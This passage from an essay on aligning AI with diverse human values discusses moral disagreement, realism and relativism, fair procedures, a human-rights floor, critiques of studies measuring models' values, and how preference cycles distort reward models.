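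Some evidence can still help, because moral disputes often come from disagreements about facts, such as the effects of the death penalty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes. Researchers could follow widows who moved in with their children and widows who didn't, and find out which group was lonelier. Anyone giving advice should want to know the result, but it wouldn't show how to weigh the widow's happiness against her son's, or whether he has a duty to take her in even if neither of them would be happier. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises a similar problem for aligning AI with people's well-being. People disagree less about well-being than about morality, but stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

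### A reference is not an ideal

Geneticists had to learn not to treat the form of a gene they used for comparison as a standard of health. They used to call the usual form "normal" or "wild type" and other forms mutations, which made any difference sound like damage. In 2015, American guidelines advised laboratories to call every difference a variant and to state separately how likely it was to cause disease.

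The reference genome has contained harmful alleles. GRCh37, the version before the current one, included factor V Leiden, which makes dangerous blood clots more likely. When software compared most people with this reference, it listed their healthy form of the gene as the variant. Geneticists could recognise the problem because they had independent evidence about who gets blood clots.

A chatbot's default answers are easier to mistake for an ideal because users receive them as advice. Someone who asks what he owes his widowed mother gets a recommendation without being told that it is merely the usual answer in the training data. Moving the default towards the world average would make it describe humanity more accurately, but wouldn't by itself make it better advice.

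### Four things a model can do with a value

The table separates four uses of the belief that a husband may sometimes hit his wife.

| Use | What the model does | Would representative data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Estimates how many people in a country hold the belief | Yes, and a survey can check the estimate |
| Describe | Explains who holds it, who rejects it and why | Yes, if the data include people's reasons |
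| Accommodate | Helps a woman whose relatives hold it, bearing in mind that they may side with her husband | Partly, since good help also depends on what the model is trying to achieve |
| Endorse | Tells a husband that he would be justified in hitting her | No |

Accommodation is a good reason for a model to learn even values that it should never recommend. A model trained only on New Zealand opinion might advise the woman to confide in her father, who might send her back to her husband. To give her safer advice, the model has to learn what her relatives are likely to think.

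Developers haven't always separated these uses. Delphi, a 2021 model, learned to reproduce people's answers to moral questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics objected that Delphi's data came from a narrow group of people, particularly because its creators presented the model as a future source of moral judgement. The survey also describes tests based on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Larger models leaned the same way as most people but gave almost the same answer every time, even where people were divided, so they would also be misleading as descriptions of people's views.

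Preference data don't separate the four uses either. A rater who prefers one of two answers about arranged marriage may think it describes the custom more accurately or may agree more with its view of it, and the dataset records both cases the same way.

One way to test whether a model can distinguish what people do from what they should do is to ask it several questions about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 scenarios, in areas such as hiring and housing, with two equally qualified candidates who differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class. They asked which candidate was likely to do better and, separately, which one should. A model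 may have to take discrimination into account to predict the outcome accurately, but it shouldn't repeat that discrimination when asked for a fair decision.

Current models can evidently distinguish describing from deciding, but not yet reliably. The team's main measure is how much more often a model treated the candidates equally when deciding than when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, so both separated the two questions in many cases. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, meaning it treated the candidates equally slightly more often when predicting. Removing a single word from a simplified prompt shifted a model's average by up to 0.46, but never changed the direction. One Claude model wrote the scenarios and another classified the answers, but a human annotator agreed with 98.8% of the classifications checked.

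Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluators should reveal which values a model expresses and leave aside what the model ought to be. That rule is sensible for measurement, but a developer still has to decide what the model will tell the husband.

### Does agreement make a value right?

Some norms are worth following because they are common. Guests bring flowers to funerals in some places and money in others, and a chatbot should learn the local custom. Gabriel similarly points out that moral beliefs help communities cooperate whether or not they match any independent facts. But a custom can keep a community stable while harming some of its members, as the survey question about beating wives suggests.

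Moral realists deny that agreement can make such a custom right. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) describes them as holding that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, and that some of these reports are true. According to *Moral realism* (Dancy, 2011), realists think everyone could agree about a moral fact and still be wrong, just as agreeing that a bomb is safe doesn't make it safe.

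A realist can still treat agreement as evidence, under conditions that the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose 1,001 people judge a moral question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 99.9% of the time. If a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time, and asking more people will make an error even more likely. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people don't judge independently. If the 1,001 people take their opinions from 11 preachers with 91 followers each, and each preacher has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 63% of the time.

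Philosophers disagree about what explains moral agreement. The realist Michael Smith, quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, thinks that moral argument tends to produce agreement because people are discovering truths. But people also come to agree through conquest, fashion and fear of their neighbours. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the challenge that evolution may have given people certain values because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those values were true. Sauer (2019) argues in *The Argument from Agreement* that agreement is even evidence against realism, because if moral facts existed independently of human minds, we would expect a lot of disagreement about them, and there is little. We can't tell from a survey of values which explanation is right, because it records what people believe and very little about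 how they came to believe it.

The comparison with genetics would work best if moral relativism were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines it as the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's, and that no standpoint is uniquely privileged. In a version Harman describes, moral judgements refer implicitly to one morality or another. If the relevant morality were whatever most people in a country believed, a representative survey would come close to measuring moral truth there.

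Relativism doesn't establish that morality is relative to countries in particular. Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country, and nearly a quarter of Tajik respondents said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A wife's standpoint may differ from her husband's, and relativism alone gives no reason to prefer his because more people share it. If the majority decided what was right, anyone who opposed slavery in a slave-owning society would have been wrong until most people agreed. In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian concludes that one version of relativism is coherent but implausible, that another makes no sense, and that at least some moral truths must therefore be objective.

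Relativism doesn't imply tolerance either. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that some anthropologists have since campaigned for human rights, which has weakened the discipline's relativism. Gardels's *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* argues that no single set of values suits everyone, so aligning AI with universal values must mean recognising many sets of values. But this recognition is itself a value that not everyone shares. Gardels gives the example of China, whose government requires AI to promote socialist values.

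### Can a fair procedure settle it?

People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair way to choose between them. Gabriel therefore calls alignment a political problem, not a metaphysical one. Even a developer who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes good principles as the product of a fair process that includes people with different views.

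On this view, representation serves a different purpose than in genetics. Including Nigerians in a genetic study makes its results more accurate for them, whereas including them in a political decision gives them a reason to accept the result even if they would have chosen differently. But that reason is weak if they had no power over the decision, and raters usually have none. Peter and Devlin describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. The public's list overlapped little with the company's own, yet Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in later models.

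*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes between variety in a model's answers and shared authority over its design. A chatbot could offer five views on marriage while the people it affects have no say in which questions it treats as matters of opinion. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives reason to doubt that any real procedure can be completely fair, because some participants will always have more power, expertise and information. Courts and elections have the same flaw, but they can still be much fairer than letting one company decide.

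John Rawls's veil of ignorance avoids some of these inequalities by having people imagine choosing rules without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be the wife would be unlikely to choose a rule that lets husbands hit their wives. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and perhaps open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit and those who lose out. The method is less helpful when the widow asks where to live, because it is hard to say what people would want for her if they didn't know their own beliefs about family.

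Even a fair process can produce an unjust result. Gabriel points out that past societies accepted practices we now consider serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

### A human-rights floor

One safeguard is a minimum standard that no majority may override, with room for disagreement beyond it. Human rights are the usual candidate. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them, though for different reasons. This standard would stop a chatbot from telling a husband that he may hit his wife, but would leave open the question of where a widow should live.

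Deciding how high to set the floor is harder. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few of the questions people ask a chatbot. Including rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, though these rights have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so developers would have to work out how those rights apply to a machine. People may also agree on a general principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed deeply over what those principles meant.

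Zhou and colleagues tested whether models with less WEIRD values are more likely to fall below such a floor. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of WEIRD countries. Three other language models then checked whether each answer violated any article of four human-rights charters, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as one. The table shows the share of each model's answers that counted as violations, from the most WEIRD model on the left to the least WEIRD on the right.

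| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are the percentage-point gaps between GPT-4 and the two least WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, under the Universal Declaration. Both models also did worse than GPT-4 on all three regional charters, so the gap doesn't depend on using a global standard.

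However, GPT-4 did better than every other model, including the two that were about as WEIRD. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD, did slightly worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters. Llama-3, which was fairly WEIRD, had the highest violation rate on two of them. The results are better evidence that GPT-4 gave unusually few objectionable answers than that less WEIRD models produce more violations.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. The parts of the survey that Zhou and colleagues list contain 279 questions. If each model gave one judged answer per question, BLOOM's total under the Universal Declaration was about ten answers higher than GPT-4's, and Qwen's was about six higher.

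Errors by the judges could easily matter at that scale. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so three of the five tested models helped assess their own answers. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges' verdicts matched the final human ones 91% of the time. If about 14% of the sample were violations, a judge that never found one would still have been right 86% of the time. The human annotators disagreed with each other on 12% of the sample, for example over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights.

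The judges sometimes confused describing a wrong with endorsing it. One survey question asked how often the authorities prevent opposition candidates from standing in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But a model can give that answer, correctly or not, without approving of the practice.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ in size, developer and post-training as well as in how WEIRD their answers are. BLOOM might give more objectionable answers because it had less safety training than GPT-4, rather than because its corpus contains 46 human languages. A convincing test would start from one current model, vary only the populations whose values it learns, and have people judge the answers.

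The Tajik answers about wife-beating show that the underlying warning doesn't depend on this comparison. A Western lean doesn't guarantee respect for women either. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

### Decolonial and decentralising objections

The Universal Declaration is also unrepresentative. The United Nations had only 58 members when it adopted the declaration in 1948, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) argues that AI companies treat Western moral philosophy as universally correct, and criticises Anthropic in particular for including the declaration among Claude's principles. Varshney also argues that even the words "helpful" and "harmless" hide the question of who is helped and who is protected from harm.

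Varshney draws an alternative from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. In this view, a soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill in battle, and a doctor who values honesty can lie to protect a patient from shock. Varshney wants communities to be able to adapt open models cheaply to their own values, and developers to draw on morality that people express through stories, pictures and dance as well as through commands.

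This is a strong objection to applying universal rules regardless of circumstances, but a weaker one to a floor, since the tradition Varshney describes has something like a floor in the common duty not to harm. The origins of the Universal Declaration don't show that it is wrong. A right that powerful states wrote down may protect people everywhere, just as a variant that geneticists first found in Europeans may cause disease in everyone. It is sensible to check whether it does, including by asking people whom the drafters left out.

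Varshney dismisses as paternalistic the worry that models could end up with too few moral limits. But the people who adapt a model for a community may think a husband is allowed to hit his wife, and she would then have little protection. Varshney acknowledges that critics fault Hindu moral thought for caste oppression and patriarchy, and replies that these are separable from the tradition. Someone in the community would still have to separate them, possibly against its leaders' wishes.

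Peter and Devlin also want to spread control more widely, but object that Varshney proposes the same scheme for every use. They compare characters in a video game with a chatbot that informs voters. A community could train the characters that portray its members, and withdraw permission if a studio misused them, without other communities' agreement. Letting each party run its own version of the voting chatbot might trap people in echo chambers, so Peter and Devlin would keep some central oversight and involve parties, citizens and independent monitors. Their examples suggest it is useful to ask whether one group's choice of values mainly affects that group or also affects other people.

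### What excluded groups may know

One good argument for including more people avoids all these difficulties because it doesn't assume that majorities are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral disagreement lists self-interest, prejudice and lack of imagination among the possible causes of moral error. People who benefit from a practice have a motive to overlook what is wrong with it, and people who have never experienced it may be unable to imagine what it is like. Those who suffer from it may know of harms that others have missed.

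A few dozen more Black controls would probably have shown that a heart variant thought to cause disease was harmless. Similarly, a few wives' accounts can disprove the claim that a custom hurts nobody, even if most of the country believes that claim. Such evidence counts even when it is rare, so this is an argument for including a wide range of accounts more than for matching each view's share of the population.

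*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* offers some support. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to requests that involved gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so a developer who asked only men would have missed much of what women objected to. When the researchers trained models on the ratings, keeping the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating did.

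The study can't show that the resulting models were morally better. GPT-4o-mini scored their toxicity, and its scores agreed with experts' 85% of the time, but toxicity is only one aspect of a good answer. Black participants rated the answers as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and no independent measure shows which group judged them more accurately.

People who have been excluded can still be wrong. Victims of one injustice can be prejudiced about another, and members of an excluded group often disagree about what would help them. Their testimony is usually better evidence that a practice causes harm than of what should replace it. The argument also supports listening to people's reasons over counting their preferences, because a rater who can only choose between two answers can't explain a harm that neither answer addresses.

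### Pluralism in a bad cause

Collecting more people's values can also distract from the question of whether anyone should build a system at all. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a satire about ValueMulch, a company that uses language models to choose which people to grind into food. ValueMulch treats values as settings. Customers can choose "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload their own moral framework, and victims have ten seconds to appeal.

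The invented results, which imitate a real paper on pluralistic alignment, show the system succeeding by its own measures. In three communities, it selects elderly people, women, immigrants and others to be killed at rates within four percentage points of what each community prefers. It also adjusts its explanations, calling the killing "a meaningful return to nature" where people honour the elderly and an efficient use of resources where they don't.

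In a serious note, Hong and colleagues say that they don't consider all alignment work evil. They object that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets harmful systems go ahead. The satire's criticism applies most strongly to methods that aim only to match a population's preferences. A minimum standard of human rights would rule out mulching, as would requiring the victims' consent. But real systems for policing or border control are harder to judge, and a developer who asks people only how such a system should behave has already assumed that it should exist.

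### When majorities contradict one another

Even if developers found a perfectly representative group of raters whose views were all acceptable, they might still be unable to identify what the group as a whole prefers. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his widowed mother should live with him. The chatbot could recommend that she move in, recommend that she keep her own home, or give no advice and leave the decision to the family. Three subgroups of raters rank these answers differently.

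| Share of population | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Move in | Own home | No advice |
| 35% | Own home | No advice | Move in |
| 25% | No advice | Move in | Own home |

Each ranking makes sense. The first group wants clear advice and thinks families should live together. The second values the mother's independence and would rather the chatbot gave no advice than told her to move. The third thinks the family should decide, but if the chatbot had to recommend something, would want it to recommend living together.

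Comparing the answers two at a time gives these results:

- 65% prefer "move in" to "own home" (the first and third groups).
- 75% prefer "own home" to "no advice" (the first and second groups).
- 60% prefer "no advice" to "move in" (the second and third groups).

Whichever answer the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one. Condorcet discovered this problem too. Collecting a larger sample wouldn't solve it, only estimate the three percentages more precisely. The problem could also be hidden if the sample were too narrow. Without the third group, 53% of the remaining people would put "move in" first and "own home" second, and the majority preferences would no longer conflict.

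A standard reward model would still produce a ranking. If raters compared each pair equally often, "own home" would score highest, because it wins an average of 55% of its comparisons, against 52.5% for "move in" and 42.5% for "no advice". The scores would imply that about 52% of people prefer "own home" to "move in", when 65% actually prefer "move in".

The result also depends on which pairs raters see, so the same representative raters could put any of the three answers first. If they never compared "move in" with "no advice", "move in" would get the highest score. If they never compared "move in" with "own home", "own home" would come first, and if they never compared "own home" with "no advice", "no advice" would.

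Geneticists don't face this problem when they combine populations, because an allele's effect in each population is a number and numbers can always be put in order, while majority preferences can form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of mild conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and the reward model in the example violates it.

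Cycles may be uncommon among real raters, and a developer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving each user the kind of answer they prefer. This doesn't work when a model has to make one decision for people who disagree, such as whether to spend a family's savings on the mother's care. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining their views and defend it to those who lose. Gabriel warns that voting on the rule may only repeat the problem, because people would first have to agree on how to count the votes.
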